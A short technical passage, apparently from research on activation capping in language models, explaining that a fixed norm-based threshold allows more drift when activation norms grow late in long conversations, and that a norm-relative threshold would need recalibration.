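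Capping also depends on the activation's norm, because the threshold τ is a length, not an angle. With τ = 30, an activation of norm 100 meets the threshold at an alignment of 0.30, while one of norm 120 meets it at 0.25. If norms grew late in a very long conversation, the same cap would therefore allow more drift. Setting the threshold as a fraction of each activation's norm would avoid this, but it would require recalibrating the cap and testing its side effects again.
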